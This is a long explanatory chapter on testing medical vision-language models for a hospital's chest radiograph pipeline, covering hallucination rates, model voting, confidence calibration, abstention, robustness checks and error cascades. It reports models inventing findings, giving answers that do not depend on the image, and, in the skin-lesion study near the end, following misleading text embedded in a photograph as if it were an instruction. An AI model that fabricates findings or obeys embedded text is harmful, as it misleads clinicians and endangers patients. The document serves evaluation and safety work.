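*HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) counted errors on a much larger scale, using 856 frontal chest radiographs of 220 patients from MIMIC-CXR. Of the radiographs, 153 were normal, 212 had one finding, 241 had two or three, and 250 had at least four. Wang and Li asked six models to do three things with each image: describe all findings, answer a yes-or-no question about one finding, and list possible diagnoses. This produced 15,408 outputs.

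BiomedCLIP, one of the six models, only matches images to the names of findings and doesn't write text. Wang and Li sorted the errors into eight types and call all of them, including omissions, "hallucinations."

| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Invented finding | Pneumonia in clear lungs | 22,560 |
| Omission | Fluid not mentioned | 13,542 |
| Reasoning error | Wrong conclusion from a finding | 2,921 |
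| Wrong severity | "Mild" for a marked change | 1,888 |
| Invented detail | A made-up measurement | 1,311 |
| Wrong location | Right lung instead of left | 1,299 |
| Generic text | Stock phrases that fit any image | 1,218 |
| Self-contradiction | Clear lungs, then pneumonia | 149 |

Software found invented and missed findings in all the outputs by matching keywords, allowing for negations, to labels extracted from the radiologists' reports. A Gemini model identified the other types of error and rated severity. GPT-5.1 was a second judge for the other five models. The Gemini model did not judge GPT-5.1, so the last six counts exclude GPT-5.1.

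Two of the study's co-authors, trained in clinical informatics, checked the results by annotating 250 outputs. The keyword software did well, with an F1 score of 0.959. The Gemini judge had an F1 score of 0.907 on 210 of the outputs, but a judge that flagged every output would have scored 0.90. The Gemini judge flagged 34 of the 38 outputs that the annotators considered free of errors. Its severity ratings were within one point of the annotators' in 97.1% of cases, which is a lenient test on a three-point scale. The counts of inventions and omissions are therefore more reliable than the severity results.

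The table shows the share of outputs with at least one invention or omission. The last column shows the share with at least one severe error.

| Model | Description (%) | Yes-or-no (%) | Diagnoses (%) | All (%) | Normal images (%) | Severe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 79.1 | 27.6 | 79.1 | 61.9 | 7.6 | 36.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 81.7 | 20.9 | 98.8 | 67.1 | 69.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 86.9 | 29.8 | 96.5 | 71.1 | 54.0 | 46.8 |
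| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.7 | 20.8 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 89.1 | 43.0 |
| InternVL2 | 97.2 | 33.9 | 98.6 | 76.6 | 70.8 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2-VL | 83.2 | 65.0 | 98.8 | 82.3 | 43.4 | 80.2 |

The type of request affected the error rate more than the choice of model did. Yes-or-no questions produced far fewer errors, so Wang and Li recommend them as a simple safeguard. But the rates were low partly because the correct answer was "Yes" for 79% of these questions. A model that always said "Yes" would be wrong only 21% of the time. LLaVA-NeXT's error rate was almost exactly that, and its balanced accuracy was 50.0%, the same as guessing. Gemini 3 Flash also leaned towards "Yes" and had a balanced accuracy of 52.7%.

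The rates for lists of diagnoses probably overstate how often findings are invented. A good list for a breathless patient includes conditions she turns out not to have, and a keyword count can treat each one as an invented finding. The hospital's system produces this kind of list, so staff should apply keyword counts only to the system's description of the image.

### Normal radiographs and rare findings

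Every model except BiomedCLIP made errors in at least 43% of its outputs for normal radiographs. Normal radiographs have no findings to miss, so these errors were invented findings. Wang and Li report that severe errors were most common on normal radiographs, at 51.9% compared with 27.4% to 43.8% for the other groups. These percentages appear to be shares of errors rather than of outputs. As a share of outputs, only Gemini 3 Flash's severe errors were clearly most common on normal images. Qwen2-VL made severe errors in 55.2% of its outputs for normal images and in more than 80% for each group of abnormal ones. Asking the models for possible diagnoses may have led them to suggest disease where there was none.

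A high rate of invented findings on normal images still matters, because many emergency radiographs are normal and one invented finding can lead to treatment for a healthy patient. The researchers suggest that the models learned from collections in which abnormal reports were too common.

The models most often invented common findings: hazy areas in the lung (29.6%), fluid around the lung (28.2%) and an enlarged heart (24.1%). They most often missed rare ones, including 75.0% of fractures and 71.2% of collapsed lungs. The rates for rare findings are rough, because only 18 images showed a fracture and 21 a collapsed lung, and label errors may have inflated them. One would expect this pattern from a model that falls back on the phrases it saw most often in training.

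### Length as a warning sign

Outputs with errors averaged 1,297 characters and those without averaged 402. Length alone predicted whether an output contained an error (AUROC 0.782). A cut-off of 745 characters caught 68.7% of the outputs with errors and wrongly flagged 10.7% of the others.

Much of this comes from mixing the three requests, since yes-or-no answers are short and contain fewer errors. Among descriptions of findings alone, the AUROC was only 0.645, which is the more relevant figure for a hospital that always asks for a description. Longer reports also have more statements that can be wrong. If each statement had an independent 10% chance of error, 34% of reports with four statements would contain an error, compared with 72% of those with twelve, even though the individual statements would be equally reliable. Forcing the model to write less could replace invented findings with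 missed ones.

### Combining six models

Wang and Li also tested whether models could correct each other by voting on each finding. The simplest rule accepts a finding if any of the six models mentions it. Stricter rules require more votes, or give more weight to some models. The published rates imply these results for every 100 findings that are really present:

| Rule for accepting a finding | Found | Missed | Invented |
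|---|---|---|---|
| Any one model mentions it | 88 | 12 | 211 |
| Votes weighted by each model's calibration | 64 | 36 | 64 |
| Votes weighted by each model's record on that finding | 48 | 52 | 32 |
| At least four models mention it | 27 | 73 | 5 |

Weighting each model's vote by its record on the finding cut the rate of invented findings by 84.8%, from 0.329 to 0.050. This reduction is relative to the any-model rule, which includes the findings invented by all six models, so the reduction relative to a typical single model would be smaller. The omission rate rose from 0.124 to 0.519. A system that misses half of the findings cannot replace a radiologist's report, and Wang and Li propose the vote only as a filter before a radiologist reads the image.

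Voting helps only if the models make different errors. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.11 to 0.82, and three well-chosen models did almost as well as all six. The hospital could use a vote to confirm findings before acting on them, but should not use it to decide that a patient has nothing wrong.

### Rates from 0.3% to 82.8%

Radiologists who judge whole reports have found much lower rates. In a 2026 study in the *American Journal of Roentgenology*, Hong and colleagues asked radiologists in the United States and South Korea to compare chest radiograph reports from four models. MedRAX, an agent that calls other radiology models, had the highest hallucination rate, at 53.8%. MAIRA-2's rate was 19.3%, Gemini 2.5's was 10.8% and Harrison.Rad 1's was 5.7%. Mall and colleagues, who cite these figures, work for the company that makes Harrison.Rad 1. But the Radiological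 Society of North America's *AI and Chest X-Rays* gives a similar range for the same study, 5% to 55%, and adds that radiologists found between 28% and 67% of the reports acceptable.

Gemini 2.5 had the second-lowest hallucination rate in the study, but the radiologists chose its reports least often. A report without invented findings can still be of little use, for example because it leaves out too much.

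Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found even lower rates in *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, which used emergency department cases. Reviewers found hallucinations in 17.4% of MAIRA-2's reports, 12.3% of MedVersa's, 11.0% of Lingshu's, 5.4% of MedGemma's and 0.3% of those from AIRead, a model for chest radiographs. They had clinically significant disagreements with 5.6% of AIRead's reports, compared with 13.3% of those by trainee radiologists. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* reports much higher hallucination rates, from 51.7% for Gemini 2.0 to 82.8% for Perplexity AI.

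The studies counted different things, so these figures don't show that AIRead is hundreds of times safer than Perplexity. Lim and colleagues evidently separated hallucinations from ordinary false positives, because they describe the single hallucination attributed to a radiologist as a misclassified false positive. Wang and Li counted hallucinations, false positives and omissions.

The hallucination rate depends just as much on whether testers count reports or statements. For the model's report on the breathless woman, the rate is 100% if testers count reports with at least one invented finding. If they count statements, 20% contain an invented finding and 80% contain an error of any kind. A study that asks for a full description will also find more errors than one that asks for a sentence.

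The patients, the reference standard and the information given to the models also differ between studies. In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, giving the models clinical context reduced the share of assessments with fabricated findings from 81.4% to 67.4%. The models may have read the images better, or they may have guessed better from the context.

Comparisons within a study are more useful, especially when they include radiologists' reports. The review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a large study in which readers noted false positives in 11.3% of their ratings of AI reports and 9.7% of their ratings of radiologists' reports. For missed findings, the figures were 18.5% and 17.8%. The AI's error rates were close to the radiologists', though they look alarming without that comparison.

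### Finding the unsupported statement

A doctor cannot tell from a rate for whole reports which sentence to distrust. Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models*, try to identify individual phrases that the image does not support. Their definition covers phrases that contradict the image or lack enough support in it. It excludes omissions and anything that nobody could judge from the image, such as how long the patient has been ill.

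The CLEAR method first splits a vision-language model's answer into short phrases. For a phrase such as "fluid around the right lung", a separate model locates the matching area of the image, and software disrupts that area. The vision-language model then answers the original request again. If it still reports the fluid, it probably did not rely on that area. CLEAR also measures how well the phrase matches the image before and after the change, and combines these signals into a risk score for the phrase.

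On MIMIC-CXR, CLEAR raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 85.10% for an earlier method to 90.23%. This measure reflects how many flagged phrases are truly unsupported as the threshold for flagging varies. Random guessing would give a score equal to the share of phrases that are unsupported, so the two scores are hard to judge without knowing that share, though the five-point gain is easier to interpret.

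Like the masking test described earlier, the method is weak on findings that affect both lungs. A correct "no collapsed lung" may also stay the same whichever area the software disrupts. CLEAR needs at least one extra run of the model for every phrase, so a report with ten phrases takes at least eleven runs. That may be practical for the few statements that would change treatment. Flagging those statements could also help doctors who correct the model's drafts, though it would not alert them to findings the draft leaves out.

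### Counting errors in the hospital's own reports

The hospital can ask the model to describe 200 consecutive radiographs from breathless patients and put its reports in the same format as the original reports. Two radiologists then mark both sets without knowing who or what wrote each report. They should check the reports against the images, and against a later CT scan where one exists. They record invented findings, missed findings, and errors of side, severity and comparison separately, and note which of these could lead to the wrong treatment.

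A hospital can reasonably require that the model's reports contain severe errors no more often than the originals, within a margin set in advance. The formula from the text-only comparison also applies here. Suppose that, in a sample of 200 patients, only the model's report has a severe error for 18 patients, and only the original does for 8. The model's rate is then 5 percentage points higher, with a 95% range of about 0 to 10. A sample of this size can reveal a large difference, but the hospital would need about 1,000 patients to narrow the range to between 3 and 7 points.

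For a rare finding such as a collapsed lung, staff can reuse the 200 confirmed cases from the accuracy test and ask the model for a general description of each. If the model recognises 80% of the collapsed lungs when asked about them but includes only 50% in its general descriptions, the pipeline should include a specific question about a collapsed lung for every patient, as long as the extra false alarms stay within the limit staff have accepted.

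## Checking whether the model's confidence can be trusted

A diagnostic system that makes errors can still be useful if it flags the cases it is likely to get wrong. If the model's confidence were low for the 76-year-old woman's radiograph, the system could send it to a radiologist before suggesting a diagnosis. This works only if the model's confidence tends to be lower when it is wrong, so the hospital has to test the model's confidence as well as its answers.

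Staff can measure the model's confidence by asking the model to state it, reading off the probability the model assigned to its answer, or running the same case many times and counting how often the answer repeats. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* found that a combined score was a better guide than stated confidence or repetition alone, though its advantage varied between models.

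### Calibration error

Suppose the hospital runs the new model on 1,000 past patients who were short of breath, and asks for the most likely diagnosis and a confidence figure for each. Staff then group the answers by stated confidence and count how many in each group were right.

| Stated confidence | Patients | Correct | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 340 | 85% | 10 |
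| 85% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 15 |
| 70% | 200 | 110 | 55% | 15 |
| 50% | 100 | 40 | 40% | 10 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of patients in each group:

0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.2 × 15 + 0.1 × 10 = 12.5 points

Researchers usually write this as 0.125. Real confidence scores are spread over the whole scale, so testers first sort them into bands. Lotfinia and colleagues used ten bands of equal width in their audit of the model swap.

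This model is overconfident in every group, but staff could correct that by treating its "95%" as 85%, and so on down the table. The hospital also needs confidence to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which a low calibration error doesn't guarantee. A model that was right for 70% of patients and stated 70% confidence for every one would have a calibration error of zero, but its confidence wouldn't help staff choose which patients to recheck.

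### Answering some cases and passing on the rest

In selective answering, the model answers when its confidence reaches a threshold and passes the other cases to a human. The same 1,000 patients give these results:

| Lowest confidence answered | Answered | Wrong | Error rate | Passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 0 |
| 70% | 900 | 240 | 27% | 100 |
| 85% | 700 | 150 | 21% | 300 |
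| 95% | 400 | 60 | 15% | 600 |

The strictest threshold halves the error rate, but a human has to deal with 60% of the patients.

A model can also abstain on one finding at a time. For example, it could report the woman's enlarged heart and leave the question of a collapsed lung to a radiologist. Yesil (2026), in *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors*, reports that this approach reduced classification errors on chest radiographs by up to a third.

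Selective answering can fail if the confidence measure is poor. Researchers compare measures by averaging the model's error rate over all confidence thresholds, from answering almost no cases to answering all of them. Declining cases at random gives an average close to the model's ordinary error rate. In *ModaLens*, using the model's own answer probability gave an average of 0.304 on one set of medical questions, better than the 0.382 for random choice. On another set it gave 0.228, worse than the 0.169 for random choice. The second set had only 186 questions, so chance may explain the reversal, but a hospital cannot assume that a model's least confident answers are the most likely to be wrong.

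### RadLE 2.0

The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India released the RadLE 2.0 exam in mid-2026. The lab's first exam measured only whether a diagnosis was right. In the new one, models also rate their confidence from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know". According to The Decoder, a high-confidence answer earns full points if it is right and loses the same number if it is wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero.

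The maximum score is 2,000 points for 200 cases, or 10 points a case. These figures are enough to score three imagined models that either answer with full confidence or say "I don't know".

| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| B | 100 | 40 | 60 | 50% | 600 |
| C | 80 | 10 | 110 | 40% | 700 |

A and B are equally accurate, but B gains 600 points by holding back 60 of its wrong answers. C comes first although it gets the fewest cases right.

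In the real exam, a panel of radiologists scored 988.7 points, and the best of the 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. A model could close this gap of about 231 points by answering "I don't know" in place of 23 fully confident errors. The Decoder reports that several models would have scored much better if they had abstained more often. Open-weight and medical models were especially bad at abstaining. They attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence.

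Other models led on the other two measures. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, close to the radiologists'. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored highest on the handover index, which combines the reliability of the answers a model gives alone, the share of cases it handles alone, and how well it passes on the uncertain ones. A hospital might reasonably prefer the most accurate model if its doctors check every answer, but the handover index is more relevant if they check only the cases the model passes on.

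The scoring rule is lenient for medical use. If a model has a probability p of being right, a fully confident answer scores 10p − 10(1 − p) points on average, which is above zero whenever p is more than 50%. The rule therefore rewards answers that are only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, even though a wrong diagnosis in an emergency department may do far more harm than a right one does good. If the points gained or lost at the middle levels are proportional to confidence, the rule also gives little reason to use those levels. A model that is right 70% of the time would average 4 points a case at full confidence and 2 at half confidence.

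### Stable answers that do not depend on the image

Another common check is to reword a question and see whether the answer changes. PSF-Med, a benchmark for medical models, provides rewordings that keep the meaning but vary the vocabulary, sentence structure, use of negation, scope or level of detail. The flip rate is the share of questions for which at least one rewording changes the answer. A high flip rate is a bad sign, but a low one is only weak evidence that the model is reliable, because a model that answers "Yes" to every question has a flip rate of zero.

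Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Consistent but Dangerous*, therefore added a second test without the image. They call an answer "dangerous" if it stays the same through every rewording and when the image is removed. They tested MedGemma 4B and LLaVA-Rad, a radiology model, before and after fine-tuning meant to make answers more consistent. They adapted five of MedGemma's 34 layers in one version and all 34 in another.

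| Model | Flip rate, MIMIC-CXR (%) | Dangerous, MIMIC-CXR (%) | Flip rate, PadChest (%) | Dangerous, PadChest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 42.9 | 25.5 | 81.7 | 9.1 |
| MedGemma, five layers tuned | 20.4 | 58.2 | 43.6 | 53.8 |
| MedGemma, all layers tuned | 4.1 | 78.6 | 23.8 | 60.7 |
| LLaVA-Rad | 30.8 | 65.4 | 1.5 | 98.5 |
| LLaVA-Rad, tuned | 21.8 | 56.4 | 25.4 | 44.7 |

On PadChest, a Spanish collection of radiographs, LLaVA-Rad would pass a rewording test almost perfectly, yet nearly all of its answers were the same without the radiograph. Its accuracy was 82.6%, but answering "Yes" to every question would have scored 81%.

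However, the "dangerous" label covers too much. A model that read every radiograph perfectly, but answered "Yes" when it had no image, would give the same answer without the radiograph to 81% of the PadChest questions, and all of those answers would count as dangerous. Sadanandan and Behzadan acknowledge that their test gives an upper limit on reliance on text. LLaVA-Rad's 98.5% is above the 81% a perfect reader would produce, but 60.7% is not. The MIMIC-CXR questions are more informative because the answer to about half of them was "Yes", so a perfect reader would have only about 50% of its answers labelled dangerous. The fully tuned MedGemma's 78.6% is well above that, even with only 98 questions.

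The reported correlation between flip rate and the dangerous share is also strongly negative (−0.89), partly because an answer that flips cannot, by definition, count as dangerous. Counting all answers that stayed the same without the image, whether or not they flipped, avoids this problem. For MedGemma on MIMIC-CXR, this share rose from 55% to 65% and then 81% as the tuning became more extensive, but for LLaVA-Rad it fell from 79% to 68%. Training for consistency can evidently make a model depend less on the image, but does not always do so.

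On PadChest, the models were more confident in the dangerous answers than in answers that depended on the image but changed with the wording. This is worrying for selective answering, because a confidence threshold would tend to accept the dangerous answers and send the others to a human. The confident answers were often right, because the question's wording was a good guide in a collection where most answers were "Yes". It would be a poor guide in an emergency department, where few patients have any given finding.

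### The same brain scan in a different order

Changing how the evidence is presented tests a model in ways that rewording does not. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on brain MRI scans of 90 patients. Half had glioblastoma, a cancer that starts in the brain, and half had tumours that had spread from elsewhere. Laboratory tests on tissue had confirmed every diagnosis. The models chose between the two diagnoses or answered "unsure".

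In one test, the researchers reversed the order of the slices. In another, they reversed the order of the two diagnoses in the prompt. In a third, they removed every slice that showed the tumour or the swelling around it. Each cell gives the result for contrast-enhanced T1 scans, then for T2 scans, which highlight water in tissue.

| Model | Answer changed, slices reversed (%) | Answer changed, names reversed (%) | Diagnosis given without tumour slices (%) |
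|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.6 / 14.4 | 5.6 / 11.1 | 26.7 / 10.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.1 / 21.1 | 6.7 / 11.1 | 58.9 / 22.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7.8 / 16.7 | 14.4 / 16.7 | 31.1 / 1.1 |
| MedGemma 27B | 23.9 / 48.9 | 59.1 / 67.8 | 76.1 / 27.8 |

Some changes corrected an error or moved to or from "unsure", so the first two columns overstate the harm. Even so, MedGemma missed 55.8% of the T2 diagnoses it had originally got right when the order of the names was reversed. When the order of the slices was reversed, GPT-5.4 reported the tumour on the opposite side of the brain from its original answer in up to 20.5% of T2 cases, although the images had not been mirrored.

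A neuroradiologist who examined 30 of the scans without tumour slices answered "unsure" every time. When GPT-5.4 was explicitly advised to answer "unsure" if the evidence was insufficient, the share of T1 scans without tumour slices that it diagnosed fell from 26.7% to 20.0%. A prompt can therefore make a model abstain more often, but GPT-5.4 still gave an unsupported diagnosis for one in five of these scans.

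The breathless woman has only one or two radiographs, so slice order hardly matters for her. Staff can still reverse the order of any listed diagnoses, or of the front and side views, and refer the case to a human if the model's leading diagnosis changes. This check catches only unstable answers, so stable ones still have to be tested with the image swaps described earlier.

### Training a model to state better confidence

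Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, trained MedGemma 4B to add a confidence from 0 to 10 to its chest radiograph reports. One version of their method, ConRad, rates the whole report and another rates each sentence. For a sentence, the training reward is proportional to

f × ln(p) + (1 − f) × ln(1 − p)

where p is the stated confidence as a fraction, and f is 1 if the radiologist's report supports the sentence and 0 if it does not. Suppose 60% of sentences of a certain kind are right. Stating 60% for them earns −0.67 on average, and stating 90% earns −0.98. Honest confidence always earns the most under this rule, because a confident error costs far more than a confident success gains.

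For whole reports, the target for the model's confidence was the GREEN score, and the calibration error fell from 0.642 to 0.106. This drop overstates how much the model learned about its own errors. The reports had an average GREEN score of about 0.25, so stating 25% every time would have brought the calibration error close to zero. The correlation between confidence and score rose from 0.14 to 0.43, which is better evidence because stating the same confidence every time could not raise it.

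The researchers then kept only the sentences above a given confidence and measured how many of them the radiologist's report supported.

| Sentences kept | Untrained: number | Untrained: supported (%) | ConRad: number | ConRad: supported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,131 | 42.5 | 6,317 | 42.1 |
| Confidence 6 or more | 6,081 | 42.6 | 4,634 | 47.1 |
| Confidence 8 or more | 5,128 | 44.7 | 2,106 | 56.0 |
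| Confidence 10 | 1,379 | 44.7 | 53 | 64.2 |

Before training, even a confidence of 10 was almost no indication of a sentence's quality. After training, sentences with higher confidence tended to be better, but the link was too weak to save a doctor much work. With a threshold of 8, the doctor would have to check two-thirds of the sentences, and about 44% of the unchecked ones would still lack support. Deleting the doubtful sentences is worse because it also removes true findings. Keeping only sentences with a confidence of 10 lowered the GREEN score from 0.262 to 0.097, so Bani-Harouni and colleagues recommend flagging doubtful sentences for review instead.

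Calibration also improved on a second collection of radiographs, where the error fell from 0.310 to 0.034 without further training. Three raters judged 50 reports sentence by sentence, and the model's confidence distinguished reports with no rejected or doubtful sentences from the rest with an AUROC of only 0.61. A hospital could use this confidence to decide which reports to check first, but it is hardly reliable enough to justify leaving any unchecked.

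ConRad adjusts only the part of the output that states confidence. Other methods train answers and confidence together. *Separating Capability from Confidence* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) argues that this can interfere with learning the answers and push confidence towards 0% or 100%. Its alternative, DualRead, trains a model to answer and then freezes it. Small separate networks then use the model's internal vectors to estimate the chance of a right answer. They do this once just before the model begins to answer, when the vectors reflect only the image and the question, and again after the answer is complete. The second estimate also uses a comparison of the answer with the parts of the image most closely related to it.

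DualRead averages the two estimates as log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], so that 90% and 50% combine to 75%. On two small models and seven sets of medical questions, its combined estimates separated right from wrong answers better than the models' stated confidence did, and were better calibrated. The answers stayed the same because the models were frozen. A hospital could not use DualRead with a closed commercial model, since it needs the model's internal vectors.

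Xie and colleagues also propose a test that works with any confidence figure. They swap the image for one that requires a different answer, and select the cases where the model was right before the swap and wrong after it. The score is the share of these cases where confidence fell, with ties counting half. In the hospital's swap example, 48 answers stayed the same after the opposite-label swap and so became wrong. If confidence fell for 30 of them, stayed level for 6 and rose for 12, the score would be (30 + 3)/48, or 0.69. A score near 0.5 would mean confidence does not respond to the image, and the hospital should not use confidence to decide who sees a radiologist.

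### A threshold for the breathless patients

The right threshold depends on the harm an error does and on how well humans handle the cases they receive. Suppose that a wrong diagnosis nobody rechecks is as costly as k urgent readings by a radiologist, and that doctors who get such a reading are still wrong for a share h of patients. The model should answer when

(1 − p) × k < 1 + h × k

which is the same as p > 1 − h − 1/k. Here p is the model's measured accuracy at a given confidence, which may be well below the confidence it states.

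If an error is considered as bad as 10 readings and doctors are wrong for 10% of patients, p must exceed 80%. In the hospital's table, only the group with a stated confidence of 95% meets this condition. Its accuracy is 85% (95% range about 81.5% to 88.5%). The model would answer for 400 of the 1,000 patients and pass 600 to a radiologist. In a department that sees 20 breathless patients a day, 12 would need an urgent reading. If staff applied the 80% limit to the stated confidence instead, the model would answer for 700 patients and make 150 errors rather than 60.

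If an error counts as much as 50 readings, p must exceed 88%. No group reaches that, so a human should see every patient. This can happen with a weak model. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, a text-only test of diagnosis, compares models with escalating every patient. Among 20 models on 900 cases, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 73.5, while the small Llama 3.1 8B scored −116.6, worse than escalating everyone.

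Doctors may also do worse on the patients the model passes on, because those cases tend to be harder. *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success* (Gueta, 2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet, describes a study in which professionals diagnosed about 37% of difficult radiographs correctly but were highly confident throughout. If the hospital's doctors were wrong for 25% of the patients passed on, the limit in the first example would fall to 65%. The group with a stated confidence of 85% would then also qualify, and only 300 patients would go to a radiologist. Staff should therefore measure h on the cases the model would pass on, instead of using the doctors' average.

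High confidence in heart failure also does not rule out a collapsed lung. Findings that can kill within hours need their own thresholds, based on how many missed cases the hospital can accept. Some patients should go to a human however confident the model is, including those whose radiograph failed to load, whose report contradicts the image, or whose diagnosis changes when staff reorder the answer options. If 8% of the 400 confident answers failed one of these checks, another 32 patients would need a human reading, for a total of 632.

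Staff should set the thresholds on one group of patients and confirm the error rate on another, because a threshold chosen to suit one sample will usually look better on that sample than on later patients. If radiologists cannot read 12 or 13 extra images a day, the hospital would do better to use the system for fewer patients than to lower the threshold to match their capacity, which would let through the errors the threshold was meant to stop.

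## Following an error through the pipeline and choosing a safer design

A confidence threshold acts on the final answer, and by then a misread image may have passed through several steps. Suppose the hospital's pipeline describes the 76-year-old woman's radiograph, combines the description with her history, ranks the diagnoses and drafts advice. If the description wrongly includes pneumonia in the right lung, the later steps treat it as fact. Breathlessness fits pneumonia, so those steps, working as designed, rank pneumonia first and recommend antibiotics.

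### How an early mistake survives

*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, a survey of more than 300 studies by Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026), lists such "cascade failures" among the open risks of medical agents. *ASCENT* (2026) measured one kind. OpenAI's o3-mini, an older text-only model, diagnosed 305 cases in stages. At each stage it received either the correct conclusion from the stage before or its own. When it worked from its own conclusions, it went wrong in 275 cases and recovered in none of them. Its F1 score at the third stage was 0.03, against 0.82 with correct conclusions. But its score was also much lower at the first stage, 0.14 against 0.66, when there was little earlier error to inherit, so the two set-ups may have differed in other ways too.

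In an example from *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026), a model had to name the type of an abdominal MRI scan. It reasoned that most such scans are T2-weighted and kept that assumption to the end without checking the image. The scan was T1-weighted. A model trained with the paper's method also started out wrong, but at the fourth step it went back to the image and used the bright fat under the skin to correct its answer. This single, selected example shows that recovery is possible, but not how often it happens.

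A correct diagnosis can also follow from a false description. *Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026) grades 607 reasoning steps that the open model InternVL3.5-14B wrote for 100 questions. When the final answer was right, 23% of the steps were false, compared with 46% when it was wrong. About half of the false steps in each group involved a misunderstanding of the image.

Later steps can make a weak observation look more reliable than it is. In one case from *MedOpenClaw and MedFlowBench* (2026), an agent drew rough boxes around brain lesions on a screen, converted the boxes to scanner coordinates and reported the lesions' diameters in millimetres. A doctor who saw only the measurements would have no reason to suspect that they were based on rough estimates.

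Some wrong diagnoses start with something other than the image. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (Yang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,089 published case reports into dialogues that reveal the history, test results and images over five or six rounds. The study tested 15 models and sorted their failures into five types.

| Error type | Patient's condition | What the model did |
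|---|---|---|
| Perception error | Bowel gas trapped above the liver | Placed the gas in the gallbladder and diagnosed a gallbladder infection |
| Visual hallucination | Malformed blood vessels in the brain, with bleeding | Described cysts that were not there and diagnosed a tapeworm infection |
| Knowledge mapping error | Tick-borne encephalitis | Recognised the key findings but matched them to another brain inflammation |
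| Premature closure | Benign nail tumour | Kept to melanoma after later tests pointed away from it |
| Information synthesis failure | Smoking-related lung inflammation | Relied on early signs of cancer and overlooked a shrinking lesion and a biopsy |

A better image reader would directly prevent only the first two. The best model, GPT-5, reached a completely correct diagnosis in 34% of cases, though published case reports favour rare and difficult diseases. More reasoning did not reliably help, as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 0.72 out of 2 in its ordinary version and 0.66 in its reasoning version.

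### Two checkers with the same encoder

One safeguard is to have a second model check the first. If each model is wrong about an enlarged heart in 20% of cases and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, so the hospital gets no warning in those cases. In another 32% of cases, exactly one model is wrong, so the answers differ. Comparing the answers therefore flags 32 of every 36 cases in which at least one model is wrong, or 89%.

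The result is very different if the models share an image encoder. Suppose that for 15% of radiographs the encoder's vectors mislead both models. To be wrong in 20% of cases overall, each model must also err on 5.9% of the remaining radiographs. Both are then wrong in

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059² = 15.3% of cases

Exactly one is wrong in only 9.4%, so comparing the answers exposes 38% of the faulty cases. Neither model has become less accurate.

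Models with different encoders can still share errors, for example because they learned from the same radiographs. If e is the error rate of each model and r is the correlation between their errors, both are wrong in

e² + r × e × (1 − e)

of cases. The correlations of 0.11 to 0.82 among the six models that voted on chest radiographs would give about 6% to 17% here, instead of 4%.

This affects which classifier the hospital buys. A classifier built on MedSigLIP is a poor check on MedGemma, because MedGemma uses MedSigLIP as its own encoder. One built on RAD-DINO would probably share fewer of MedGemma's errors, but staff would have to measure the overlap on their own radiographs.

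### A fault that reached both parts of a system

Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled or Independent?*, measured shared errors in a system that sorts photographs of skin lesions into cancer and non-cancer. One part retrieves the five most similar photographs from a reference collection and takes their majority label. The other part, a vision-language model, receives the photograph and the retrieved cases and gives the final answer. The researchers used 344 photographs from 206 patients and averaged the results for two small open models.

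The main fault they introduced was misleading text inside the photograph, which a model may follow as if it were an instruction. In a separate condition, they blurred or compressed the photographs. They also changed the order of the steps while keeping the models, photographs and faults the same, so that retrieval used either the whole photograph or a version already cropped to the lesion.

| | Whole photograph (%) | Cropped first (%) |
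|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy without a fault | 76.6 | 77.2 |
| Both parts wrong, share of all cases | 35 | 55 |
| Both parts wrong, share of faulty cases | 43 | 71 |
| Faulty cases that a disagreement reveals | 57 | 29 |

A faulty case is one in which at least one part was wrong. The last three rows come from photographs with misleading text.

The order matters because software shrinks each image before retrieval. Shrinking the whole photograph mostly removed the fault, so the retrieval part often stayed right and contradicted the model. Cropping first preserved the fault, and both parts then made the same mistake. At least one part was wrong in roughly four-fifths of cases under either order, so cropping first mainly hid errors that a disagreement between the parts would have revealed. An accuracy test on clean photographs would have missed this because the two versions performed almost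 equally well on them.

The additional steps also made the system more vulnerable to misleading text. Paul and colleagues counted stable errors, in which the model gave the same wrong answer in at least four of five runs. With misleading text, the rate rose from 6% to 29% for the vision-language model alone and from 5% to 44% for the crop-first system. The crop-first system's increase was 1.7 times as large (39 versus 23 percentage points). Its stated confidence still averaged 86%, so a confidence threshold would have let most of the stable errors through.

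The researchers then added a check. When the two parts disagreed or the image had unusual statistics, the system reran the model without the retrieved cases and abstained if the new answer was unstable. With whole-photograph retrieval, this cut stable errors from 38% to 16% of the answers given, and the system still answered 82% of cases. When the system cropped the photograph first, the rate fell only from 44% to 40%.

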